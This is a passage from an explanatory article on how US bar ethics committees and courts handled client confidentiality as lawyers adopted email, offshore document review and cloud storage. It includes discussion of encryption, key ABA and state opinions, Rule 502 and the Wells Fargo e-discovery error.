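The legal premise had just survived a challenge in *United States v. Councilman*. Prosecutors charged a man who ran an online bookselling business and provided email addresses to other booksellers. He allegedly had his system copy some of their incoming messages so that he could profit from them. South Carolina's committee had feared in 1995 that an operator would read his customers' mail in roughly this way. According to the Justice Department manual *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, two of three appeals judges decided in 2004 that the wiretap law did not cover messages copied from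 the computer's memory. The full court withdrew that opinion the same year and reversed it in 2005, holding that the law covers email stored briefly as part of its transmission.

In *Risky Mail* (2012), Rebecca Bolin of Yale Law School called Hricik's original article "soothing" and set out renewed concerns about confidential email between lawyers and clients. By then the ABA had begun to qualify its advice.

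### Why lawyers did not simply encrypt

Encryption was available throughout as a technical answer to the objection. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program, in 1991. Each user has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key, which stays secret. The sender's software locks the message with the recipient's public key, and only the matching private key can unlock it. An operator who copies the message in transit cannot read it.

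A lawyer could not adopt encryption alone, however, because the client also needed compatible software and a key, and someone had to confirm that the key belonged to the client. A firm also had to make sure it could still open its files if an employee left with the only private key. Luce, who lectured on the subject at the time, recalls that early encryption was "kludgy; clients hated it, and so did lawyers". By 1999, according to Masur, a user of a popular email program could encrypt a message by clicking an icon, but setting up the system was still a substantial job.

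Both sides of the debate turned to a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Judge Learned Hand considered tugboats that had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand held that a whole industry could be careless. In a later case he put the general idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

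B < P × L

For routine email, the probability of harm (P) seemed low and the burden of encryption (B) was high, because B included the trouble to the client as well as the price of the software. Hricik and Falkingham asked whether encryption was a precaution the law would require even if most lawyers didn't use it, as a court had once ruled about radios on tugboats. They answered, "Not today." Masur expected a court to require encryption eventually, as B fell. They disagreed mainly about the numbers, and nobody had a reliable figure for P.

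Meanwhile, clients wanted email. On May 23, 1997, a week after the Illinois opinion and shortly before South Carolina's reversal, the *Colorado Journal* ran a story headlined "Bill Gates Tells Law Firms: No E-mail, No Deal". Microsoft insisted that all its lawyers have email, explaining, "We won't deal with them unless we have that kind of access." Luce believes the bar accepted email only because clients demanded it. Anderson (2001), in *Transmitting legal documents over the Internet*, quotes another writer making a similar point. Client demand also made it harder to insist on formal consent, since the clients whose secrets were at stake were often the ones asking for email.

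Familiarity also helped email gain acceptance. LLRX's *Treat E-Mail Like Other Communications* (1998) argued that people trusted telephones and faxes because they had long used them and seldom heard of interceptions, while email was new and the press was full of stories about hackers. That difference faded as more people used email without apparent harm.

Demand was probably the main reason the committees reconsidered email, though the evidence rests partly on timing and recollection. Demand does not fully explain why they approved it, because cellular phones were popular too and the committees kept warning against them. Email, however, traveled by wire, as did communications lawyers had always been allowed to use. The analogy was imperfect, as Masur showed, but it gave the committees a principled way to approve what clients already wanted. Most mail providers eventually began encrypting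 messages between their servers automatically, long after lawyers had started using email without that protection.

### Section 4548 and the courts

New York's legislature dealt with privilege separately. Its 1997 statute, first numbered 4547 and now section 4548 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, protects privileged messages sent electronically even if the people who deliver them may have access to the content. South Carolina's committee had worried about operators having such access, and it cited the New York provision when it changed its mind.

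The statute applies only to communications that are already privileged. It rules out electronic delivery only as the "sole reason" for losing privilege, so a court could still find another reason. One early commentator, quoted by Masur, complained that the statute did not address "snoopers who have nothing to do with the transmission".

Courts that considered the question mostly accepted email. In a 2005 bankruptcy case, *Asia Global*, a trustee sought messages between a company's former officers and their personal lawyer, which the officers had left on the company's computers. According to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Risky Business*, the court first said that using email does not by itself waive privilege, and that under the prevailing view, lawyers and clients had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The harder question was how using the company's system affected the privilege.

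Later disputes have turned on similar facts, and encryption has had little to do with them:

- A Massachusetts judge upheld privilege for an employee named Evans, who had written to a lawyer through a Yahoo account on an employer's laptop that automatically saved images of the screen. FindLaw's *Automatic Copying of Emails Doesn’t Kill Privilege, Court Finds* reports that the employer had warned staff it could track the websites they visited, but not that it would monitor the content of their messages.
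- A federal court in Washington upheld privilege for a prosecutor who had written to a personal lawyer from a government account. The ABA Journal's *Prosecutor's E-Mail Sent to His Lawyer on a Work Account is Privileged* explains that the office allowed personal use and that the prosecutor did not know it had access to the account.
- In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court refused privilege for an employee's messages on the employer's system. Porte Brown's *Emailing with Your Attorney from Work* contrasts this with the case of Lara Curto, who kept the privilege after using an outside email service on a company laptop at home.

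The North Carolina State Bar concluded from such cases in 2012 that the outcome depends on a "myriad of factors" bearing on whether the employee reasonably expected privacy. New York courts also consider how people behave, despite section 4548. The New York Law Journal (2016) describes a dispute in which the plaintiff said the defendant had often left a Gmail account open on a shared office computer and had given employees the password. The court read the statute as a legislative finding that people in a privileged relationship reasonably expect privacy in email, but added that email was subject to the same conditions as any other confidential communication.

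In the Evans case, the judge cited the ABA's 1999 opinion to support the ruling. Masur had feared something similar, that if enough committees repeated that email was private, courts would accept it without examining the technology, and the committees' "ungrounded beliefs" would acquire the force of law. The judge used an advisory opinion about lawyers' conduct, which contained a mistake about routing, as evidence of what a client could reasonably expect. The ruling was still defensible, because by then people generally regarded their email as private, and the privilege depends on reasonable belief rather than perfect secrecy.

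### Opinions 11-459 and 477R

The employer cases exposed a gap in the 1999 opinion, which had concentrated on email in transit between lawyer and client. A message can cross the internet safely and then be stored on a computer that belongs to the client's opponent. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 11-459* (2011) repeated that lawyers may generally use unencrypted email, but added a duty to warn the client where there is a significant risk that a third party will gain access. The standard example is an employee suing an employer. The lawyer should tell the client, preferably before the first substantive email, not to discuss the case on a work account or device.

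Encryption in transit would not protect this client, because the employer reads the message after it arrives. A warning takes almost no effort and addresses a risk that had actually caused people to lose the privilege.

The ABA's committee revisited the 1999 opinion in Formal Opinion 477, issued on May 11, 2017, and released a revised version, 477R, about a week later. Since 1999 the ABA had added the "reasonable efforts" rule and its five factors, along with a comment that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of technology. According to LawNext (2017), the most notable change was the statement that some circumstances call for "particularly strong protective measures", such as encryption. Above the Law's *When It Comes to Cybersecurity, Solos Need Best Practices, Not Ethics* (2017) called the opinion "a sharp departure" from the old position.

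That overstates the change. The 1999 opinion already had an exception for highly sensitive information, and the new opinion, as quoted in McGuireWoods's summary, held that unencrypted routine email "generally remains an acceptable method of lawyer-client communication". The larger change was in the committee's method. In 1999 it had asked whether email as a medium was private enough, and had answered for nearly all messages at once. In 2017 it expected lawyers to assess the particular information and risk, choose safeguards to match, check that they worked, and keep them up to date. For some highly sensitive information, a lawyer might have to avoid electronic communication altogether.

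Luce had written in 2003 that the answer on encryption should change if email became easier to intercept or encryption became easier to use, and approved of the new approach. It is more demanding for a small firm, which may not know how its email works. Luce had little sympathy for ignorance as an excuse, and compared sending client confidences over unsecured public Wi-Fi without encryption to flying a client to a meeting in an aircraft the lawyer had never learned to fly.

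## Outsourced document review and offshore legal work

Critics of email worried that an operator might read a client's messages. A lawyer who outsources document review hires strangers to read the client's files, so the lawyer cannot answer the confidentiality objection by arguing that nobody will read them. Encryption only partly helps, because the reviewers need the documents in readable form.

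Document review is part of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents. Someone has to copy the client's files, load them into a database and search them, then read the results and mark which documents are relevant and which are privileged. An outside provider may do any of these jobs, and by the mid-2000s some providers did the reading in India.

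Offshore legal work was attractive because it was cheap. *Ethical Considerations Relating to Outsourcing of Legal Services by Law Firms* (Ham 2008) mentions Indian lawyers who tagged documents for as little as $20 an hour. The Washington Times (2008) put the average charge for offshore legal work at about $40 an hour, a quarter to a third of the American price. The industry was still small. *Outsourcing Overseas* (Hierschbiel 2008) cites an estimate of about 100 companies employing 600 to 800 Indian lawyers, and a widely repeated forecast that annual revenue would grow from $80 million to $4 billion by 2015.

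Clients wanted the savings from outsourcing, just as they had wanted email. Ham cites reports that large firms such as Jones Day and Kirkland & Ellis had been asked to send basic tasks to India. Corporate lawyers held a session called *Outsourcing/Offshoring First Level Document Review in an Era of eDiscovery* (2007) at the Association of Corporate Counsel's annual meeting.

### Technicians who could see the files

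Bar committees had long allowed outsiders to handle client information for office purposes. The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 473* (1977) let a lawyer give confidential information to an outside accounting agency, with proper safeguards, without telling the client first, though the client could still object.

In October 1995 the ABA's ethics committee applied similar reasoning to computers in Formal Opinion 95-398, which concerned a maintenance company that needed access to a lawyer's files. According to McGuireWoods, the committee said the lawyer must ensure the company had reasonable procedures to keep the files confidential, and would be "well-advised" to get a written assurance. The committee did not make prior consent a condition. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* (2010) adds that if the company leaked something likely to affect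 the client's position or the outcome of the case, the lawyer might have to tell the client.

The committee reasoned that lawyers already used outsiders for accounting, photocopying and paper disposal, and that none of them could do the job without some access to client files. State committees mostly agreed. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (1998) allowed outside technicians into a shared network without client consent, on two conditions. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Opinion 05-04* (2005) found implied authorization for a software company to enter a firm's document database remotely. The Massachusetts committee reasoned that everyone knew computers needed servicing, and that a lawyer whose system had crashed might be physically unable to remove the confidential files first. The lawyer still had to get written assurances that the company would enter only for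 technical support and only when necessary.

Document review requires more trust than database repair, because a reviewer has to read and understand a client's letter to decide whether the other side should see it, while a technician may only come across it. As early as 1995, a Maryland State Bar Association committee questioned in an opinion whether a lawyer could adequately supervise secretaries and paralegals who worked for another business in another state.

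### New York City's opinion and the ABA's

The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2006-3, issued in August 2006, was one of the first on sending legal work abroad. The committee treated foreign lawyers as nonlawyers because they were not licensed in New York. It allowed New York lawyers to send them work, provided the New York lawyers supervised it rigorously, preserved the client's confidences, checked for conflicts of interest, billed appropriately, and obtained the client's consent in advance "when appropriate".

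The association's later *Report on the Outsourcing of Legal Services Overseas* explains that a lawyer did not have to tell the client "reflexively" about every use of an overseas provider. Disclosure and consent became more appropriate if the nonlawyers would play a significant role, if they needed confidential information, if the client expected only the firm's own staff to do the work, or if the firm would charge more than cost. But if an assignment required the lawyer to disclose confidential information, the lawyer should get informed consent first. Reviewers can hardly avoid seeing confidential information in a client's documents, so this test nearly always calls for consent to outsourced document review.

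Conflict checks also protect confidentiality, because a reviewer who works for both sides of a dispute, even in different months, could carry one side's secrets to the other. The New York City report suggests a questionnaire in which the provider and its reviewers list their recent matters, clients and opponents. Copying and scanning companies don't need this check, though the report advises against discussing the case with them.

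In August 2008, the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 08-451* gave outsourcing national approval. It called the trend "a salutary one for our globalized economy" and pointed out that a small firm could take on a case with a huge number of documents by hiring temporary help. The lawyer remained responsible for competent work and, under Rule 5.3, for supervising any nonlawyers who did it.

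The committee then said that a lawyer choosing a provider should, at a minimum, consider checking references and investigating the backgrounds of the provider and any agency supplying the staff. Interviews and questions about the agency's hiring practices might also be useful. For sensitive information, the lawyer should consider checking the security of the premises and the computer network, and "perhaps even its recycling and refuse disposal procedures". Sometimes a personal visit would be prudent, even to a distant office. The committee called written confidentiality agreements "strongly advisable" and told lawyers to verify that the provider was not working for the client's adversaries on the same or a related matter.

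Outsourcing companies had welcomed the opinion, but Sharon Nelson, a lawyer who ran a technology company, was less impressed. In *Dancing in the Minefield* (Nelson, 2008), she counted eleven things the committee required or recommended for work sent abroad. She thought many lawyers would find it safer to outsource within the United States, but expected the foreign industry to grow anyway because it was so much cheaper.

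### When the client had to agree

The ABA's opinion was strictest about consent. In 1988 the committee had decided that a firm ordinarily need not tell a client about a temporary lawyer whom it closely supervised. A client who hires a firm implicitly consents to its sharing information with its personnel, and a closely supervised temporary lawyer is much like an employee, whom the firm can dismiss for misconduct. In 2008 the committee found that firms usually lacked this control over outsourced workers, especially those employed by another company. It called such relationships "attenuated" and required the client's informed consent before the lawyer revealed any protected information.

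This reasoning is hard to apply. The same opinion required the lawyer to supervise outsourced work effectively, and a lawyer who did so could argue that the relationship was no longer attenuated. Read literally, the consent requirement might also cover the photocopy shop that the committee gave as its first example of outsourcing. The committee mentioned its own 1995 opinion only in a footnote and didn't explain whether a lawyer now needed the client's consent to use a computer technician. Illinois's committee evidently thought not, because in 2010 it relied on both ABA opinions to approve an outside network administrator and asked for reasonable safeguards but not consent.

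The North Carolina State Bar had already adopted a firmer rule in April 2008. Its 2007 Formal Ethics Opinion 12 required lawyers to disclose the use of foreign assistants and get the client's *written* informed consent. The committee explained that clients reasonably expect the lawyer they hire to do the work using the firm's own resources. That reason also applies to outside assistants in the United States, and the opinion refers to "foreign, or other, assistants".

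Three years later, a firm wanted to send dictation and scanned documents abroad for typing. It had investigated the typing company's security and found it extensive, but the North Carolina State Bar's 2011 Formal Ethics Opinion 14 still required written consent. This time the committee relied on the risk that a foreign country might protect confidential information less than the United States does. It cited New York's Opinion 2006-3 as reaching a similar conclusion, but the New York City report describes Opinion 2006-3 as limited to substantive legal work and lists transcription among the services that opinion did not cover.

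North Carolina's rule was easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the lawyer could put the consent in the agreement the client signs when hiring the firm. Such a clause gives the client a real choice if the lawyer explains it properly, but if it is buried among the billing terms, the client may sign without ever having thought about where the work is done. The committee also exempted online storage on foreign servers, reasoning that outsourcing, unlike storage, requires disclosure to third parties.

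The states were less divided than ABA Journal's *Do Tell* suggested. It listed Ohio and North Carolina as requiring client consent, and Vermont and Massachusetts as accepting implied authorization. Ohio's board wrote that clients justifiably expect confidences to "remain within the law firm", and made an exception only for a temporary nonlawyer supervised as closely as an employee. The Vermont opinion concerned a computer consultant retrieving files, and the Massachusetts one concerned software support. Neither committee had approved letting outsiders review a client's documents without asking the client.

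The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Ethics Committee Advisory Opinion #2011-12/05* (2011) separated the jobs more sensibly. A lawyer wanted a local company to scan a client's documents and an Indian company to review them for relevance, confidentiality and privilege. The committee considered each step:

- *Scanning.* The lawyer probably did not need to tell the client, since most clients would expect the firm to get this done as cheaply as possible.
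- *Sending.* With so much data going over the internet, the lawyer should encrypt either the files or the connection, and consult the client about the level of protection.
- *Reviewing.* The lawyer had to discuss the arrangement with the client beforehand, including its risks and alternatives, because even a sophisticated client might not anticipate it.

This approach is based on what the outsider will do with the information and whether the client would be surprised. A technician and a reviewer may both work for another company in another city, so this approach explains why they deserve different treatment better than the ABA's test of attenuation does.

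In 2012, the ABA amended its official comments but not the rules. ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* quotes the drafters as calling the changes "neither an endorsement nor a rejection" of outsourcing. Under the new comments, a lawyer should ordinarily get the client's informed consent before bringing in lawyers from outside the firm. For nonlawyers, the comments to Rule 5.3 call for reasonable efforts but set no general consent requirement.

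### The case against sending work abroad

Florida's committee saw no ethical distinction between hiring a provider overseas and hiring one locally. Ham thought this overlooked the real difficulties. A lawyer who leaks a client's secret can lose their license, but no American bar can discipline a paralegal in Hyderabad. New Hampshire's committee agreed, and expected the state's Supreme Court to hold the New Hampshire lawyer responsible because the court was unlikely to sanction an overseas company. That gives the lawyer a strong reason to choose a provider carefully, but it does little to deter a reviewer who is offered money for a document.

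A confidentiality contract supplies some of the missing deterrence if a court will enforce it. The ABA's committee warned that if the lawyer and the provider had a dispute, foreign courts might not give "prompt and effective remedies", and the client could lose information or see the project disrupted. Ham advised hiring a company with an American office and American-licensed lawyers or managers, which would give the lawyer someone to sue in the United States.

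A lawyer's contract with a foreign provider did not bind that country's government. The New York City report observed that some governments have much wider powers to seize property than American authorities do. It said that if this was true of the country in question and relevant to the case, the lawyer should discuss it with the client and get consent. Most civil-law countries did not treat communications with a company's in-house lawyers as privileged, but they were stricter than the United States about revealing a client's identity or materials. Lawyers had to ask whether they could outsource work involving trade secrets or documents under a court's seal at all, and they could not send information offshore where federal law prohibited it.

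Distance also made supervision harder. Ham asked how an attorney could directly supervise staff ten time zones away, and found no consensus on whether a videoconference could replace a visit. He noted that the most practical advice so far had come from the overseas providers, who had an interest in encouraging the business. North Carolina said a lawyer should not hire a provider if distance, language or time zones prevented adequate supervision.

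These objections show that a leak abroad would be harder to punish or repair, but not that one was more likely. Neither the ABA's committee nor North Carolina's cited an actual leak by an overseas provider. The committees therefore had good reason to prefer vetting and client consent over a ban. Consent addresses the problem of foreign courts better than that of supervision, because a client can decide to accept a known legal risk but has little way to judge how well a lawyer will check work done at night in another country.

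### The surveillance suit

The most ambitious objection concerned the American government. In May 2008 a law firm in Bethesda, Maryland, sued President George W. Bush and Acumen, an Indian outsourcing company that had offered the firm litigation support. It also sued unidentified American lawyers who were Acumen's customers.

Newman McIntosh & Hennessey's *Amended Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2008) argued that foreigners living abroad have no Fourth Amendment rights, so the government considered itself free to intercept any communication with a foreigner at one end. It alleged that the government intercepted as many as three billion communications a day through a program called ECHELON. By this reasoning, an American lawyer who emailed documents to India was putting them where the government could read them without a warrant. The client would lose Fourth Amendment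 protection and, the firm feared, attorney-client privilege.

One part of the complaint was especially awkward for the bar committees, because consent from a lawyer's own client did not protect the opposing party. In discovery, lawyers receive documents from their opponents as well as from their clients. Even if a client refused to let its documents leave the country, the opposing lawyer could still send them to a review company in India. The firm asked the court whether lawyers needed the consent of whoever had produced the documents.

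The firm also asked the judge to order every American lawyer who had sent data to foreigners overseas to disclose all such transmissions, and to give the president 180 days to establish protective procedures. Few courts would have granted these remedies. ABA Journal's *D.C. Area Law Firm Sues Over Outsourced Legal Work, Alleges Privilege Issue* reports that the firm also wrote to bar officials in the District of Columbia and Maryland.

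Acumen Legal Services (2008) moved to dismiss the case in August. It argued mainly that the firm had not identified a single intercepted document or injured client, and so lacked standing, the personal injury a plaintiff needs in order to sue. A federal appeals court had rejected a challenge to government wiretapping on that ground the year before. Acumen added that a firm worried about its opponents could ask a judge for a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with documents. This is a good solution for documents produced in discovery, as long as the litigant requests the order in time.

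Acumen's answer on privilege was weaker. It relied on the surveillance statutes, under which interception does not end privilege. As with cordless phones, that rule helps only if the communication was already confidential. Acumen also argued that there was no evidence that the government was more likely to obtain foreign transmissions than domestic ones, but this did not address the law firm's central point that the law protected foreign transmissions less.

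No judge ruled on any of this, including the surveillance objection. *Newman Outsourcing Suit Withdrawn* (Nelson, 2008) reports that the law firm asked to turn the case into a class action, the court refused, and the firm withdrew the suit the next day, 13 days after Acumen's motion. Nelson's source was the president of the company whose Indian lawyers had drafted that motion. The ABA's opinion, issued while the suit was pending, discussed seizure by foreign authorities but not interception by American ones.

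### Making mistakes cheaper

Another risk of document review is that a privileged document is sent to the opponent by mistake. Before 2008 the consequences depended on the court. A few courts held that only a deliberate disclosure waived the privilege, and a few held that any disclosure did, however careful the lawyer had been. Most considered whether the lawyer had taken reasonable care and had promptly asked for the document back. Some courts also found "subject matter waiver", which meant that by disclosing one memo the client could lose the privilege for every other communication on the same subject.

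In *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.*, the defendants mistakenly produced 165 possibly privileged or protected electronic documents, and a federal magistrate judge held that they had waived protection for all of them (Christin, 2009). Lawyers who feared such a ruling had to check every record before handing anything over. One court estimated that electronic discovery could involve "millions of documents" and that checking each one could cost more than the case justified.

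Congress responded with Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which President Bush signed into law on September 19, 2008. Under the rule, as set out in the judiciary's *Proposed Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2007), a mistaken disclosure in a federal case does not waive privilege or work-product protection if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and then promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Under its explanatory note, which Congress adopted (McGuireWoods, 2008), only an intentional disclosure can cause subject matter waiver.

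The rule also lets a federal judge order that disclosure in the case will not waive protection, even if the parties were careless. Such an order binds outsiders and other state and federal courts. A private agreement to return documents, often called a clawback agreement, binds only its parties unless a judge includes it in an order.

Rule 502 made outsourced review less risky, because a party that accidentally disclosed privileged documents could keep the privilege if it had taken reasonable care. Under the explanatory note, the number of documents and the time available both matter, and using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as a reasonable step. A party that had vetted its provider and checked samples of the work would presumably be in a better position than one that had done neither. But Rule 502 is a rule of evidence, so it does not excuse a breach of the duty of confidentiality,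 and an opponent who has read a memo still knows what was in it after returning it. Mondaq's *New Federal Rule of Evidence 502* warned that the rule would save money only for litigants willing to accept potentially significant trade-offs.

### The Wells Fargo release

In 2017 a lawyer for Wells Fargo gave Gary Sinderbrand, a former employee of the bank, confidential information about roughly 50,000 of its customers. Sinderbrand was suing his brother Steven, who still worked there, for defamation in a New Jersey state court. The bank was not a party to that case, but in February Sinderbrand's lawyer subpoenaed it for emails.

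According to Mintz's *Monkey See… Now, How NOT To Do* (2017), the bank then agreed to search four people's mailboxes. A discovery provider ran the searches, and the bank's outside lawyer, Angela Turiano, reviewed about 2,500 emails for confidentiality and privilege. On July 6 Turiano sent 1.4 gigabytes of documents, which turned out to include material that nobody had reviewed. The files contained spreadsheets of customers' names, Social Security numbers and investment portfolios. Two weeks later, Sinderbrand's lawyer in a related New York case told the bank's lawyer about the mistake. *The New York Times* reported it the following day.

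Turiano at first said the error came from working with an outside company that was supposed to screen the documents, IBTimes UK's *Wells Fargo data leak* reports. In a later affidavit, Turiano acknowledged that the review software had shown only some of the search results at a time, and that Turiano had mistaken these for all of them. "I only reviewed the first thousand documents", Turiano wrote, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Data Breach Was Blunder by Lawyer* (2017). Mintz's account gives a much higher figure of 2,500 emails.

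ABA Journal's *Lawyer's e-discovery error led to release of confidential info* also quotes Turiano as saying that documents marked for redaction went out unredacted and that some documents may have had the wrong codes. Turiano said "I misunderstood the role of the vendor", apparently having expected the vendor to do something it did not do.

Mintz points out that Turiano also sent the files without a protective order or a confidentiality agreement, so the bank had to go to court to get them back. Judges in New York and New Jersey barred further release and ordered Sinderbrand to delete copies and surrender the disc. Rule 502 would have helped little, because the main harm came from exposing customers' financial details, most of which had never been privileged.

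Sinderbrand's side called the production "grossly negligent." Mintz's *Wells Fargo PII Epic Fail Chapter II* (2017) reports that they asked the court to order the bank, its lawyers and the provider to identify the documents produced by mistake and certify under oath the efforts they had taken. Turiano blamed the other side for showing the material to the press, which made the damage worse but did not cause the original release.

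By Turiano's own account, most of the fault was the lawyer's. The provider may have contributed if its software gave no clear warning that more documents remained, or if the provider had agreed to apply the redactions and failed to. But Turiano was in charge of the matter and understood neither the software nor the division of labor. Turiano could have found the problem by asking the provider how many documents the search had returned and comparing the answer with the number reviewed. Reference checks and a visit to the provider's office would not have revealed it.

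## Cloud storage

A lawyer who stores files "in the cloud" keeps them on a provider's computers and reaches them over the internet. Often the lawyer also runs the provider's program through a web browser, an arrangement called software as a service, so the firm's drafts, bills and calendar are in the provider's data center too. A storage company, unlike a document reviewer, does not have to read the client's files. North Carolina's committee relied on that difference in 2011 when it exempted foreign servers from its written-consent rule.

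The familiar objection was that the provider's employees or a hacker could open the files. The cloud also raised the worry that lawyers could lose access to them. The New York City Bar Association's *The Cloud and the Small Law Firm* (2013) warns that a firm's internet connection may fail on the day of a deadline, or that a bankrupt provider's creditors may claim the servers. Lawyers must look after clients' property as well as clients' secrets, so the bar committees had to consider both problems.

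### No ban to reverse

The committees accepted cloud storage without first rejecting it, despite the earlier warnings about cellular phones and email. In 2014 the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi listed the 19 states he knew to have considered the issue, and all 19 allowed lawyers to use the cloud if they took reasonable steps to protect client information. Illinois reached the same conclusion in 2016 and Nebraska in 2019.

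The agreement was less impressive than the list suggests. Some of the opinions predate the cloud as lawyers came to know it. Riker Danzig (2013), a law firm, noted that New Jersey's committee had still not directly addressed whether cloud storage satisfied the duty to preserve client property. The committees also borrowed heavily from one another. New Hampshire's committee adopted "the consensus among states", and the Alaska Bar Association acknowledged that its opinion "draws heavily" on New Hampshire's.

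Some of the borrowing was careless. The Vermont Bar Association's *Opinion 2010-6*, which discusses events of October 2011 despite its number, says New Jersey's opinion stresses client consent, but that opinion mentions consent only when it restates the general duty of confidentiality. The copying did less harm than it had with email, because the committees were mostly repeating a standard of care rather than a mistaken claim about how the internet works.

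### The file room and the warehouse

A lawyer asked the New Jersey Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics for permission to scan incoming documents and retrieve them "at any time from any location in the world". The committee agreed in *Electronic Storage And Access of Client Files* (2006), known as Opinion 701, but still required lawyers to keep the originals of documents such as wills and deeds. The opinion is sometimes dated 2005. The *New Jersey Law Journal* published it on April 10, 2006, but the official file linked in Vincent's *Cloud Technology*, a guide to the state opinions, has December 2, 2005 in its name, so the committee probably finished the opinion in late 2005 and published it the following spring.

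The committee then raised a harder case itself, in which a firm kept client files on an outside internet company's server that other customers also used. The committee's own 1983 opinion suggested caution, because it had let two law firms share word-processing equipment only after noting that each kept its files on separate floppy disks in its own office. The committee declined to conclude from this that a firm must control the server. Such a rule would have excluded every outside provider, and small firms could not afford their own technical staff. It might not have made the files safer either, since a specialist company could well protect them better than a law firm.

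The committee set two conditions. The provider had to have an enforceable obligation, contractual or otherwise, to keep the files confidential, and the lawyer had to use available technology to guard against foreseeable break-ins. A lawyer who prudently judged that the arrangement met both conditions had taken reasonable care. This did not guarantee that the files would be secure, but a lawyer cannot guarantee that a file room will never be burgled either. The committee was stricter about email than the ABA had been in 1999, because it told lawyers to password-protect any confidential document they emailed.

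Nevada's committee issued its Opinion 33 on February 9, 2006. As the Illinois State Bar Association later quoted it, the committee reasoned that storing data with an outside company did not necessarily reveal it to anyone. A dishonest employee of the provider or a hacker might look at the files, but this risk was "no different in kind or quality" from the risk that the lawyer's own employee or a burglar would get into the paper files. Lemons, Grundy & Eisenberg's *Maintaining client confidentiality when working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that the committee compared online storage with a warehouse full of boxes. The lawyer did not need the client's consent, but had to choose a provider that seemed reliable and require it to keep the information confidential. The ABA had said much the same about computer maintenance companies in Opinion 95-398.

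The warehouse comparison describes responsibility better than it describes risk. A burglar has to visit the warehouse and carry the boxes away, but a hacker can copy files from another country and leave the originals in place. The New York City report accepted the comparison with cleaners, copy shops and couriers only "to a point", because the cloud let many more people near the data and gave providers far more control over it. It also said that few law firms could match a provider's security, which was central to the provider's business. New Jersey and Nevada attached conditions to their approval, so a lawyer who accepted the comparison could still have to ask what a particular provider had promised.

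### How much to spell out

Arizona's committee went into more technical detail in Opinion 09-04, of December 2009, which concerned a law firm that wanted to let clients open their own files online. Slaw's *Ethics and the on-Line Storage of Client Documents* (2010) quotes the plan that the committee approved. The firm would encrypt the connection, give each client's folder a random name and password, and store every document inside as a PDF with its own password. The committee reaffirmed its 2005 opinion, which allowed electronic storage if lawyers took "competent and reasonable steps" to prevent disclosure. It added that a lawyer who did not understand online security had to learn about it or consult someone who did, and that the firm should review its precautions periodically.

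Within a month, Slaw showed the opinion to John Simek, a computer forensics expert, who found several gaps. The plan included no log that would alert the firm if someone kept trying passwords. One common kind of PDF password prevents a person from changing a document but not from reading it. Simek also wanted a professional to test the system periodically by attacking it. A reader of the article described a medical project that used long, secure web addresses. Within ten hours of the first tests, users had replaced them with short links. The committee had approved a reasonable plan, but a lawyer who simply followed it would have missed problems that an expert quickly found.

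New York's committee was less specific. In the New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 842* (2010), a solo practitioner asked about backing up client files with an online service that used passwords and encryption. The committee allowed it with reasonable care, which "may include consideration of" four steps:

- making sure that the provider has an enforceable duty of confidentiality and will tell the lawyer if it receives a legal demand for client information;
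- investigating the provider's security and its methods of recovering data;
- using available technology against foreseeable break-ins;
- finding out whether the provider can erase all its copies and move the files elsewhere if the lawyer leaves.

The first and third suggestions come almost directly from New Jersey, which had made them conditions. The New York committee also relied on its own 1977 opinion about outside accounting agencies and its 1998 opinion approving email. It was firmer about the lawyer's duties after signing up. The lawyer should periodically check that the security remains effective. A lawyer who learns of a breach at the provider must investigate whether it exposed any client's information, notify the affected clients, and stop using the service unless the provider gives assurances that it has fixed the problem. The committee also told lawyers to follow the law of privilege,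 which was changing too.

The most serious resistance within a bar came from North Carolina, and it concerned the conditions for using the cloud, not whether lawyers could use it. The first draft, in 2010, approved software as a service if the lawyer "effectively minimized" the risks. According to eDiscovery Law's *North Carolina Bar Association Issues Proposed Ethical Opinions Approving Use of SaaS* (2010), a companion draft set out 23 questions that a lawyer should be able to answer satisfactorily about a provider. In April 2011 a new draft made a series of precautions mandatory.

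Rocket Matter's *Legal Cloud Computing Association Responds to ABA and North Carolina State Bar* describes the requirements from a provider's point of view. Lawyers would have had to investigate the provider's finances and either review security audits themselves or hire a professional to do it. They would also have needed an agreement making the data center's employees agents of the law firm, with a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty) to protect client information. The providers' trade association replied that no large data center would accept that liability for a few legal customers. It said that Google and Microsoft would refuse to negotiate and that smaller companies would leave the state.

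The providers were probably right on this point, though they had an obvious interest in easier rules. A solo practitioner who pays a small monthly fee has no leverage over a company the size of Microsoft, so the agency clause would have amounted to a ban for most small firms. Slaw's *North Carolina Revisits Cloud Computing Ethics Opinion* reports that several legal bloggers also objected. By October 2011 the committee had dropped the mandatory list.

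In the final version, the North Carolina State Bar said that mandatory measures "would create a false sense of security" because the risks kept changing. It recommended that lawyers read the provider's terms, agree with the provider on how it would handle confidential information, and evaluate its security and backups. The contract should require the provider to return or destroy the data on request, and the firm should be able to retrieve its files in a usable format if the provider closed. The State Bar relied on its earlier opinions on waste paper and cordless phones, and on a 2008 opinion allowing clients to view their files online. It also cited Arizona's Opinion 09-04 as agreeing with the 2008 opinion.

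Committees that declined to issue a checklist usually still listed points for lawyers to consider. Vermont's committee said a checklist was "not appropriate" but gave seven matters a lawyer would often need to understand and four more to consider. Illinois declined to set specific requirements but suggested seven inquiries. These lists differ from the abandoned North Carolina draft mainly in letting a lawyer skip an item for a good reason. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves cautious lawyers unsure how much is enough and gives careless ones an excuse to do very little.

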